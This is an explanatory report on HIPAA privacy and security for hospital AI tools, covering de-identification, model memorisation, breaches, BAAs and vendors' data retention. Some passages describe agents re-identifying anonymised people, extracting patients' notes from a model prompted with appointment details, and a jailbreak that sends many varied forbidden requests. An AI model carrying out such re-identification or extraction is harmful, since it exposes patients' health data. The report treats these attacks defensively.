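AI agents that search the web are a newer threat. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews about work, each based on a real person's public web pages, and removed the direct identifiers. The five strongest of the 15 set-ups tested named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Six of the 15 were right at least 89% of the time when they expressed high confidence. Masking names of people, places and organisations helped little, as at least one model still identified 85% of a sample of the interviews that models had been able to solve. In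 *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings. The agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older matching method.

Neither experiment used patients' notes, and every person in Wen and Li's test had a web page to find. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real anonymised interviews, but could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%). Most pneumonia patients are harder to find than someone with a website. But Sweeney needed only a newspaper report, and an agent can now run that kind of search cheaply for thousands of records.

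### The case for accepting the risk

Defenders of de-identification can point out that these are small numbers from favourable conditions. HHS says a match requires an unusual record, a source that lists the same details alongside names, and a way to connect the two. Blood pressure readings may be unique to one patient, but no public register lists them. An attacker also needs a motive, and a criminal who wants medical records can more easily steal ones that still include names.

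This argument holds for most patients, but it is weaker for a patient with a rare disease or one whose accident made the local news, because an average risk of 0.34% can hide a much higher risk for a few people. A hospital also cannot recall data after releasing it, and re-identification attacks will improve. Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026) argues that companies can no longer comfortably treat data stripped of identifiers as low-risk. A contract that forbids re-identification costs the hospital almost nothing, though HIPAA does not require one.

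Removing more text would lower the risk further, but it damages the data. Philter had 6.7% precision on the nursing notes, so about 14 of every 15 items it removed were not identifiers, and it deleted nearly 8% of the ordinary text. Some of the language models that Palacios and colleagues tested found almost every identifier but made thousands of unnecessary removals in 100 notes. A model that rewrites a note can also introduce errors. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. For example, software that mistakes "Parkinson's" for a surname would delete the patient's diagnosis.

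### When a model reproduces its training records

Training a model on records that still contain identifiers creates another way to identify patients, because the model can reproduce text from those records. It is more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, so the same sentences about a patient can appear in a dozen notes.

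Researchers measure memorisation in several ways. They can give the model some details and check whether it continues with text copied from a real record, or test whether it reveals a fact, such as a diagnosis, in different words. They can also try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data, which is called membership inference.

In 2021 Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from a BERT model trained on intensive-care records, without meaningful success. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a newer and much larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-practice patients. They then tested how much an attacker could learn from it, varying what the attacker already knew. An attacker who knew only public facts, such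 as age, occupation and marital status, learned essentially nothing about sensitive diagnoses, with an average score of 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But when the attacker knew the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and clinic, all of which an appointment reminder contains, nearly 96% of the model's outputs included passages copied from that patient's notes, often from several visits. The average score for diagnoses rose to 0.74, with 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. To rule out lucky guesses from age or sex, the researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. The average score for those patients was 0.22 lower, so most of the leak came from training.

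Some of the figures overstate the privacy risk. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as "negative for chest pain". When the model mentioned HIV, it was right every time, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 1% of the patients in the training data. The researchers also tested a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. That training might suppress such leaks, or it might make the model more willing to answer intrusive questions. Even so, an estranged husband who finds an appointment card is a realistic attacker, and the details on the card were enough to produce a leak.

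### Is the model itself PHI?

HHS's de-identification guidance does not address whether a model trained on patient records can itself be PHI. PHI includes health information that someone could reasonably use to identify a patient. A model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues trained seems to fit that definition, because anyone with the right prompt can get part of a named patient's record out of it. The model's weights hold that information as numbers, as a compressed file does.

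The opposite view is that a model is closer to a statistic. HHS says the average age of a health plan's members is not PHI, even though it is calculated from individual records. A sepsis model that has learned how much weight to give a fast heart rate is much like that average. An attacker also has to supply a patient's name to get anything out of a model, although finding a patient's paper file requires the name too.

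If a model reveals no more about the patients in its training data than about similar patients outside it, a hospital can reasonably treat it as a statistic. If it reveals more, the hospital should treat the weights as PHI. Sending the model to a vendor would then be a disclosure, and theft of the model could be a reportable breach. A hospital that has not made this comparison should assume that a language model trained on identifiable notes is PHI.

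Training on de-identified notes puts the hospital in a much stronger position, but de-identification will miss some names, and the model may memorise them. Under HHS's guidance, if the hospital or its business associate identifies a patient in de-identified data, that information becomes PHI again.

### Differential privacy and synthetic data

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one patient. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

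Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Versions used in practice also allow a very small probability of failure. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, including the patient can make any result at most 11% more likely. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000 times, which guarantees very little on paper. The usual method caps how far each training example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

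Unlike de-identification, this guarantee does not depend on spotting every name or predicting what an attacker knows. Its drawback, according to Dhiman, is a measurable loss of usefulness that grows as ε shrinks. Rare diseases are likely to suffer most, because noise that hides one patient among thousands can also hide a pattern that only twenty patients share. Hospitals also need to check whether the guarantee applies to each note or each patient. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average, and a guarantee of ε = 1 for each note weakens to ε = 14 for a patient with 14 notes. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, does not prevent memorisation unless they add a protection like this.

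Synthetic data consists of artificial patient records generated by a model trained on real ones. Developers can use it to build and demonstrate software without touching PHI. But the generator, like any other model, can memorise its training data, so an "artificial" record may reproduce a real patient's. Dhiman therefore recommends training the generator with differential privacy and testing each data set before release for vulnerability to membership inference and for records that are too similar to real ones.

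The example hospital could safely use synthetic charts to check that the discharge tool handles a failed allergy request or a missing medication list. It should not rely on them to measure how often the tool gets a dose wrong, because synthetic notes may lack the odd abbreviations and contradictions that cause such mistakes. For that test, the hospital needs real notes, under full HIPAA protection.

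## What security does the law require, and where do hospitals fail?

The HIPAA Security Rule covers all electronic records that still identify patients, including those in AI logs and test sets. It binds both hospitals and business associates. HHS issued the rule in 2003 and last amended it in 2013, and it does not mention AI. Paula Stannard directs the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA. In April 2026 she told a conference that the rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026).

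### Required and addressable measures

The rule sets broad standards, such as access control, and lists specific measures under many of them. Hospitals must carry out the measures marked "required". Others are "addressable", a term that is easy to misread as "optional". A hospital must assess whether each addressable measure is reasonable and appropriate in its setting. If it is, the hospital must adopt it. If not, the hospital must record why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

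Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, is addressable for both stored data and data sent over a network. In its January proposal to overhaul the rule, HHS (2025) argued that encryption is already reasonable and appropriate in most circumstances, because most software now has it built in.

A federal appeals court read the current text more loosely in 2021, when it threw out a $4.3 million HHS fine against the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. A thief had stolen an unencrypted laptop from a doctor there, and staff had lost two unencrypted USB drives. Together the devices held data on about 35,000 people. One of the court's reasons was that the rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt data, which the hospital had, but does not require that the mechanism protect every device.

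For the example hospital's discharge tool, the main measures work out as follows:

| Measure | Status | In the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Required | Covers every place where the tool puts PHI |
| Unique user identification | Required | The tool and each administrator have their own accounts |
| Audit controls | Required | Staff can see who searched the index or opened the prompt log |
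| Authentication | Required | The system checks the identity of each person and program |
| Automatic logoff | Addressable | Idle screens showing drafts close |
| Encryption of stored data | Addressable | Covers the index, prompt log and backups |
| Encryption in transit | Addressable | Covers traffic between the EHR, the tool and the model |

### Risk analysis

A hospital must assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all its electronic PHI. According to HHS, a thorough analysis already requires an inventory of the hospital's technology and a map of where PHI moves and where it may be stored. If the hospital uses AI, the analysis must also consider the type and amount of PHI the tool reads, who receives that data, and who sees the output.

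For the discharge tool, the inventory should include the search index, the prompt log and the developers' test sets, as well as the server that runs the tool. For each one, the hospital then judges what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Suppose three administrators can open a prompt log covering 20,000 stays with only a password. Passwords are often stolen and the harm would be severe, so the hospital should rate this a high risk. It could reduce the risk by adding a second login step and deleting old prompts after 90 days.

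The hospital has to repeat the analysis when its technology changes. A new model version might count as a change, and so might letting the tool read a patient's whole chart instead of the records from one stay.

Morgan Lewis lists three AI risks that OCR has identified: data leakage, data poisoning, and exposure of PHI to a company that has not signed a BAA. Data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from or reads, threatens integrity more than confidentiality. For example, an intruder who deletes an allergy from a note could cause the model to write a dangerous summary without taking any data out of the hospital.

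### Service accounts, search indexes and prompt logs

The discharge tool logs in to the EHR through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted it, so it covers service accounts.

A service account can be more dangerous than a physician's account because it can open more charts. A physician may treat 15 inpatients, but the tool has to be able to open the chart of any patient going home. A carelessly set up account may also open the charts of people who were last at the hospital ten years ago. The hospital can limit the account to current inpatients and to the types of data a summary needs. It should also keep the account's credential out of the program's code, where a developer could copy it by accident.

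The tool needs its own account, not one shared with an employee or another program. Even then, the EHR's log may show only that "the discharge tool" opened a chart, so each request should also include the name of the physician who made it. Tracing requests to a physician is harder with AI agents, because they initiate many requests themselves.

When a tool copies EHR text into a search index, the EHR's access limits do not automatically carry over. For example, an EHR might hide psychiatric notes from most staff, but if the tool indexes those notes without the restriction, any user's search could return them. The developers have to store each note's restrictions alongside its text and check them at every search.

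Audit controls have to cover the prompt log as well as the chart, because reading the log reveals much the same information. Someone also has to review the audit records promptly, or the hospital could miss signs of misuse, such as one account requesting 300 summaries at 3 a.m.

Encrypting the index and log protects the hospital if someone steals a disk or a backup. It may also spare the hospital from notifying patients, since the notification duty applies only to unsecured PHI. But encryption does little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, because the system decrypts the data for any authenticated user.

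### How large breaches happen

Hospitals, health plans and business associates must report breaches affecting 500 or more people to HHS, which publishes them. The HIPAA Journal (2026) counted 770 such breaches in 2025, a record, and another 200 in the first three months of 2026. An early count showed a fall in 2025, but HHS added no breaches to its list during that autumn's 43-day government shutdown and caught up later. That early count, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends*, put the number of people affected at 61.6 million at least.

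Breaches were worse in the summer of 2026. The seven largest that HHS lists between 22 June and 28 August affected about 40.3 million people, including 15 million at DentaQuest, a dental insurer, and 9.5 million at Aesto, a business associate.

Most breaches used to involve stolen equipment or paper. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) analysed 6,612 large breaches reported since 2009. Theft fell from 68% of breaches in 2010 to under 2% in 2024, while hacking and similar incidents rose from 4% to 81%. An AI tool's index and logs are stored on the kind of networked server that attackers now target most.

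Business associates were involved in 29.5% of the breaches in Ignatovski's data, and those breaches accounted for 44.8% of the people affected. Their share of breaches rose from about 21% in 2014–2019 to nearly 37% in 2020–2025. His figures for 2025 cover only 178 breaches, but leaving that year out barely changes the result. In the first half of 2026, business associates were involved in 43% of large breaches, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Business Associates Face Increased Regulatory Scrutiny as Vendor Breaches Soar* (2026).

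These figures show that a hospital's exposure depends heavily on companies whose security it cannot inspect day to day. They do not show that vendors have weaker security than hospitals, because hospitals now send vendors far more data than they did in 2009, and one break-in at a vendor can produce separate reports from many of its clients. Keeping data in-house does not remove the danger. *Data Breaches Announced by HCA Healthcare; Blossom Health* (Alder, 2026) reports that HCA Healthcare, which runs 189 hospitals, discovered an incident in August 2026 that compromised patient and employee data.

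### Change Healthcare and Oracle Health

Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group company, processes insurance claims and prescriptions for much of American health care. In February 2024 criminals attacked it with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack affected 192.7 million people, a figure Change confirmed only twenty months later, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026). It also stopped prescription processing and insurance payments across the country for weeks, according to the *Annual Healthcare Cybersecurity Report* from Indiana's state cybersecurity council (IECC).

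UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The Security Rule requires authentication but does not specify MFA.

The outage matters for AI because the Security Rule also protects availability. If physicians stop writing summaries themselves and the discharge tool goes down for three weeks, the example hospital would have to discharge about 1,150 patients without draft summaries. It needs to plan for such an outage and practice following the plan.

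The Oracle Health breach of 2025 involved old data on servers that Oracle had acquired with Cerner, a large EHR vendor, and had not yet moved to its own cloud. Early that year, an intruder used stolen customer credentials to copy patient records from some of these servers. In March, the news site BleepingComputer reported that Oracle had told the affected hospitals they would have to decide for themselves whether HIPAA required them to notify patients. AI projects can leave similar old data behind, such as an index that nobody deleted after a pilot was abandoned.

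### Breaches involving AI companies and tools

Xsolis, a Tennessee company, uses AI to help hospitals decide whether patients meet the criteria for admission (HealthExec, *Healthcare AI vendor suffers data breach, exposing patient records to hackers*). A phishing email let an attacker into its network in January 2026. HHS lists 1,396,519 people as affected (Ticong, 2026, *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People*). The breach was one of the two largest of the 66 reported in June 2026, and the other was also at a vendor (Rosanes, 2026, *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches*).

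Serviceaide left a database belonging to Catholic Health, a hospital group in Buffalo, open to the public for nearly seven weeks in autumn 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients* calls Serviceaide an agentic AI company, but Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025) describes its work for the group as IT support and does not attribute the exposure to an AI tool. The database ran on Elasticsearch, a common search program that developers also use to build indexes for AI tools. Serviceaide found the exposure on 15 November 2024, but its letters to patients are dated 9 May 2025, because it spent much of that time working out whose data the database contained. A hospital that keeps a list of what goes into each index could notify patients much sooner.

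Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an AI tool that the institution had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Security reviews of approved tools cannot prevent such uploads. A hospital also has to find out which public chatbots its staff use, block the ones it does not trust, and offer an approved alternative that is good enough for people to want to use.

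The causes of these incidents were a deceptive email, a database open to the public and an employee using the wrong tool. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a model leaked its training data in any of them. Attacks on models may become more important as hospitals give models more access, but for now a hospital would probably gain more from fixing ordinary weaknesses.

### Penalties for missing risk analyses

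The most common finding in OCR's enforcement record is that the organisation never did a proper risk analysis, according to *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026* (2026), by the compliance company Medcurity. OCR cited this failure in its cases against the insurer Anthem, which paid $16 million in 2018, and Athens Orthopedic, a clinic in Georgia that paid $1.5 million in 2020. Both payments also covered other failures.

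OCR penalises vendors too. The HIPAA Journal names eight business associates that paid in the past two years, including an accounting firm. Morgan Lewis reports that OCR also plans to take action against organisations that identify their risks but have no detailed plan for managing them. A hospital that rates its prompt log as high risk and then does nothing has therefore created a record that OCR can use against it.

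### The January 2025 proposal

HHS published its proposed overhaul of the Security Rule on 6 January 2025 (90 FR 898), two weeks before President Biden left office. The proposal would largely end the distinction between required and addressable measures and add many specific duties.

| Measure | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Required, with limited exceptions |
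| MFA | Not specified | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Technology inventory | Implied by risk analysis | Written, and includes AI software that handles PHI |
| Scans for known weaknesses | Not specified | At least every six months |
| Penetration tests (simulated attacks) | Not specified | At least every 12 months |
| Checks on business associates | Assurances in the BAA | Written verification of technical safeguards |

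The MFA exceptions cover certain medical devices and emergencies in which MFA is not feasible. In those cases the hospital would generally have to use other protections, such as a stricter firewall. MFA suits people better than programs, since a service account cannot read a code from a phone. The hospital could protect the discharge tool's account differently, for example by accepting its credential only from one server.

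HHS discusses AI in the explanatory text, mostly to clarify how the current rule applies. It says the HIPAA rules protect PHI in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a hospital or its business associate maintains for its covered work. This supports treating a model that has memorised patient records as PHI, though the passage gives no way to tell whether a particular model contains any. HHS would also expect the inventory to list AI software trained on PHI, even if clinicians never use it.

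HHS warned that criminals were using AI to write more convincing phishing emails and could eventually use it to break into systems. It also thought hospitals would probably have to invest in AI for defence. The proposal would require a scan every six months, which looks infrequent against attackers using AI, but it would also require hospitals to watch continually for newly reported weaknesses and fix them.

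### The dispute over cost

HHS estimated that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. In December 2025, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives (CHIME), which represents hospital technology chiefs, and more than 100 hospital groups and other providers asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. They objected to the financial burden and called the deadlines unreasonable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that they also argued the proposal contradicts the Trump administration's deregulation policy.

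HHS argues that most of the proposal only spells out what hospitals should already be doing. It also calculated that the changes would cover their cost if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7 to 16%. That percentage depends heavily on how many people breaches would otherwise affect. HHS estimates that the rule would cost an annualised $6.8 billion, and its figures imply that breaches cost about $500 for each person affected. To break even, the rule would have to reduce the number of people affected by about 7% in a year with a breach the size of Change Healthcare's, or by about 22% in a year when breaches would affect 61.6 million people.

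Neither calculation counts delayed care, which HHS could not price. That omission favours the hospitals' side, since an outage like Change Healthcare's does harm well beyond the cost of notifying people. But national totals also don't show how the cost is spread across hospitals. A small rural hospital may need the same penetration test as a large one and have far less money to pay for it. Requiring MFA and encryption everywhere, while giving small hospitals longer to meet the costlier duties, would answer much of the objection.

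### The proposal is not yet law

The 2025 changes are not final or in force, although many web pages describe them that way. The final amendments that HHS published in November 2026 changed the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule.

HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the security proposal. It has since moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long term action", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The new date is only a projection, and HHS released the Privacy Rule amendments three months after a recent target of August 2026. If HHS meets the July 2027 target and keeps the proposed timetable, hospitals would have to comply by about March 2028, 240 days after publication.

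Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. Troutman Pepper Locke also thinks a substantially revised rule is most likely and an unchanged one least likely. Stannard has said OCR will weigh the proposal against the administration's call for "common sense regulation".

The example hospital can encrypt the discharge tool's data and require MFA for its administrators before the final text is published. HHS already expects encryption in most cases, and both measures are cheap for a new system. The hospital has more reason to wait before paying for outside compliance audits or rebuilding its whole network, because those requirements may change or disappear.

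## What must be in place before patient data goes to a cloud model?

A hospital may send protected health information to a cloud model if the company that receives it has signed a business associate agreement and the hospital's risk analysis covers the service. The main official source is the HHS Office for Civil Rights' guidance on cloud computing, published on 7 October 2016 (Mintz, *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, 2016). The guidance predates today's language models, but its reasoning applies to them.

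Under HHS guidance, a cloud company that stores PHI for a hospital is a business associate even if it holds only encrypted data without the key. According to HHS's *If a CSP stores only encrypted ePHI*, encryption hides the data but doesn't stop malware from corrupting it or keep it available in an emergency. A company that runs a model has an even weaker case for exemption, because it normally has to decrypt prompts to answer them.

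The "conduit" exception covers companies that only transmit PHI, such as internet providers, and generally not those that process or store it, according to HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”*. A cloud company that handles PHI without a BAA must still follow HIPAA, as Health Data Management's *New guidance lays out HIPAA obligations for cloud computing* points out, and the hospital that sent the data has broken the rules too. OCR took action after an organisation stored more than 3,000 people's records on a cloud server without a BAA.

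The hospital and the cloud company can divide some security duties. For example, the hospital might check each user's identity while the company encrypts the data and protects its own administrative tools. HHS wants both sides to confirm the division in writing. If the hospital fails to do its part, OCR will take that into account when it investigates.

### What a BAA must contain

HHS lists ten requirements for a BAA. It must state how the vendor may use and disclose PHI, and forbid any other use or disclosure unless the law requires it. The vendor must follow the Security Rule, report breaches and other unauthorised uses, and help the hospital when patients ask to see or correct their records. If the vendor takes over one of the hospital's own privacy duties, it must follow the rules for that duty. It must also let HHS inspect its books and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions.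 When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if that is feasible. The BAA must also allow the hospital to end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

A BAA can include all ten and still leave open much of what matters for AI:

| Issue | What the required terms settle | What the hospital can add |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The vendor may use PHI only as the contract allows | A ban on training with PHI or with data de-identified from it |
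| Retention | Return or destruction when the contract ends | Deletion of prompts after a set number of days |
| Human review | Nothing specific | Who may read prompts, for what reason, and a log of each time |
| Location | Nothing | The countries where the vendor may store and process PHI |
| Liability | Nothing about who pays | A higher limit on damages for breaches |

Location matters partly because foreign laws may give other governments access to the data. The liability limit is easy to overlook because it is usually in the main service contract. Suppose the example hospital pays $200,000 a year for the discharge tool and the contract limits damages to one year's fees. If a leak exposed a full year's 20,000 patients, the harm would be about $10 million at the $500 per person implied by HHS's figures, and the vendor would owe at most 2% of that.

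Vendors can cite a BAA's "management and administration" clause to justify training. The clause is optional in HHS's sample BAA, so a hospital may want to delete it, but a vendor may also rely on it to check prompts for misuse. The hospital would do better to explicitly allow misuse monitoring and forbid training.

### The example hospital's chain

A small software company supplies the discharge tool and pays a model company to process its prompts. The model company rents computers in a cloud company's data centre. The hospital's EHR vendor also hosts the patient records.

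| Link | Agreement that HIPAA requires |
|---|---|
| Hospital and EHR vendor | BAA |
| Hospital and tool vendor | BAA |
| Tool vendor and model company | Subcontractor BAA |
| Model company and cloud company | Subcontractor BAA |
| Hospital and model company | None, unless the hospital buys access to the model itself |

The EHR vendor and the tool vendor both work for the hospital, so they don't need a BAA with each other. If the EHR vendor sold the tool as part of its own product, the tool vendor would become its subcontractor, and the hospital would sign a BAA only with the EHR vendor.

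Each agreement has to pass the same restrictions on to the next company, which is hard when a small vendor buys from a large one. The hospital might require the tool vendor to delete every prompt within seven days, but the vendor cannot comply if the model company keeps prompts for 30 days. The vendor probably cannot negotiate different terms. OpenAI, for example, lets eligible API customers accept its standard BAA by clicking "Agree and enable" in their settings. The hospital should therefore read the model company's terms before it writes its own BAA.

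HIPAA gives each business associate in the chain up to 60 days after discovering a breach to report it to its own customer. If the cloud company, the model company and the tool vendor each took the full 60 days, the hospital would hear about a breach 180 days after the cloud company found it. HHS's sample BAA suggests that the parties may want a stricter deadline, and a hospital could ask that each company report within five days.

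A hospital that knows of a pattern of serious violations by its business associate must take reasonable steps to stop them, under the regulation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to inspect every subcontractor, but the hospital needs a current list of them so it can include them in its risk analysis.

### What the AI companies offer for PHI

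The large AI and cloud companies all sign BAAs, but each agreement covers only certain products and settings. Their terms in late 2026 were broadly as follows:

| Company | Covered | Examples of what is not covered | How long prompts are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, and the API with modified retention | ChatGPT Business, live web search through the API | Up to 30 days in API misuse logs by default; approved customers can opt out |
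| Anthropic | "HIPAA-ready" API and Enterprise accounts | Batch and file features of the API, most test versions | At least 30 days for the strongest models by default |
| Amazon | Bedrock, which runs models from many companies | Features that Amazon specifically excludes | Depends on the model, from zero to 30 days |
| Microsoft | Azure services within the scope of its BAA | Bing search in its Foundry AI service | 30 days by default; zero for approved customers |
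| Google | Google Cloud services on its BAA list | Services not on the list | Depends on the model and settings |

Training is less of a problem than retention. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Google Cloud's terms also require the customer's permission. Microsoft's documentation rules out training on prompts for models it sells directly, according to a reply on Microsoft Learn, the company's support site. These promises don't bind the tool vendor, which also sees the prompts and may want to train its own model.

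A covered feature can still keep PHI for a long time. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists uploaded files and search indexes among the API features that customers may use for PHI. But OpenAI keeps both until the customer deletes them, even under "zero data retention", a setting under which OpenAI otherwise discards prompts and answers after processing. If the discharge tool uploaded each chart as a file and never deleted it, OpenAI would hold 20,000 charts after a year, even with the BAA in force. The tool can avoid this by sending the chart text within each request.

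Features that connect a model to other services send data outside the BAA's protection. Anthropic lets customers use connectors to outside services, but its *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers* excludes the data that goes through them. When a customer adds Bing search to Microsoft's Foundry, data flows outside the customer's compliance boundary, and Microsoft does not apply its usual data-protection terms. A model that searches the web for a drug interaction could put a patient's age, diagnosis and town into the search query. The discharge tool doesn't need web search, so the hospital can require the vendor to switch it off.

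The agreement that covers a model can also depend on who sells it. Microsoft says its standard terms include a BAA for customers bound by HIPAA. But when a customer uses Claude through Foundry, Anthropic processes the prompts, according to a reply on Microsoft Learn. Anthropic's list of covered services includes Claude in Foundry, but a note in its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* excludes services bought through another company's cloud. A reply to Tran (2026), *BAA for Azure Foundry models*, on Microsoft's support forum suggests that Microsoft's BAA covers Anthropic's models. A hospital or vendor that plans to use Claude through Foundry should get written answers from both companies about whether a BAA covers this use before sending any PHI.

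The lists of covered products also change often. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* includes any other service that OpenAI identifies as eligible, so what a signed contract covers can depend on a web page. The hospital should save a dated copy of that page and have someone check the live page whenever the vendor adds a feature.

### Do the strongest models keep prompts?

Hospitals can use the strongest models with PHI, but some of those models come with extra data retention. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from what it calls Covered Models for at least 30 days by default, on every platform, according to its *Covered Models*. These models include Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model. Anthropic's BAA allows PHI in them through the HIPAA-ready API. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 are not on the list, so hospitals that require zero retention can use those instead.

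Anthropic retains this data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one kind of attack in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Automated systems check the stored text. A small group of approved staff can read it in limited circumstances, such as when those systems flag it, and the company logs each access.

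Monitoring for misuse is needed even if the hospital only summarises routine cases, because a thief with the discharge tool's credentials could send the model anything. Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials. A stronger argument against monitoring is that it creates another store of PHI. With 55 discharges a day, a 30-day log would hold the details of about 1,650 patients.

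In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across stored requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of any alert (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The customer keeps the text in its own storage. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

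Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had just called retention "essential" in a risk report and predicted that customers would dislike it. Within three weeks, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage. Willing attributes the change to complaints from customers, many of them in regulated industries, and writes that health-care providers could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks. Some hospitals' own policies or contracts may prohibit that storage, but HIPAA allows a business associate to keep PHI for 30 days under a suitable BAA.

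Both systems still store the text, but in a different place. In the example hospital's chain, the model company's customer is the tool vendor, so "customer-controlled" storage would belong to the vendor. The hospital would need to cover that storage in its BAA or ask the vendor to keep the data in the hospital's own cloud account.

While Anthropic introduces its new system, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention, but only for their own internal applications. A vendor selling a discharge tool to hospitals would need separate terms with Anthropic to offer them zero retention. On Amazon's Bedrock, the temporary arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic for both models for up to 30 days.

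OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers if it gives written notice. It may then keep the text in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires them to. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep any text its software flags and let staff read it. OpenAI allows PHI under both arrangements once it has set up the customer's account for them. A hospital that has promised patients that no outsider will read their records should ask the vendor to pass on any such notice immediately.

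These conditions can change quickly, as Amazon's terms show. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon now keeps the text and may have its own staff review it, but does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Customers can set their account to zero retention, and Bedrock then rejects any request to a model that requires storage. This helps prevent a developer from switching to a newer model and unknowingly creating a log. The setting applies to one geographic region at a time, so a vendor that adds a backup region has to set it again there.

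### What "HIPAA compliant" can mean

HHS does not certify products as "HIPAA compliant", though vendors often advertise AI tools that way. OCR doesn't endorse or recommend any cloud service either, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing Issued by HHS*. At best, the phrase means the vendor will sign a BAA, protects its own systems as the Security Rule requires, and offers settings that let a hospital meet its duties. Outside audits against security standards such as ISO 27001 can support some of these claims, but they don't test whether the hospital has a lawful purpose or sends only the data it needs.

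The large companies are more careful with their wording. OpenAI tells customers that a BAA does not by itself make an application compliant. AWS's *HIPAA Eligible Services* uses "eligible" for services that a customer may use with PHI after signing a BAA and configuring them properly. Two hospitals could buy the same discharge tool, and one could still break the law by giving every employee access to the tool's prompt log.

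The hospital can test a vendor's claims before sending out any real patient data. It could run 100 synthetic charts through the tool, each with a unique made-up name, then ask every company in the chain, one day later and again after 31 days, what it still holds. The vendor can search its own logs and indexes for the names. The hospital would have to take the model company's word for anything the vendor cannot search, but the test would still expose many forgotten logs.

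### Private links, customer-held keys and confidential computing

Technical protections can support a contract's rules on PHI by limiting what the cloud company is able to do with it. A private network link carries traffic between the hospital's systems and the model over the cloud company's own network instead of the public internet. Since ordinary connections already encrypt data in transit, the main benefit is that the hospital or vendor can make its account reject requests from anywhere else, which would prevent a thief who copied the discharge tool's credential from using it at home. The link does not stop an intruder who is already inside the hospital's network or control what happens to the prompt after it arrives. It has almost no effect on speed, but cloud companies charge for it.

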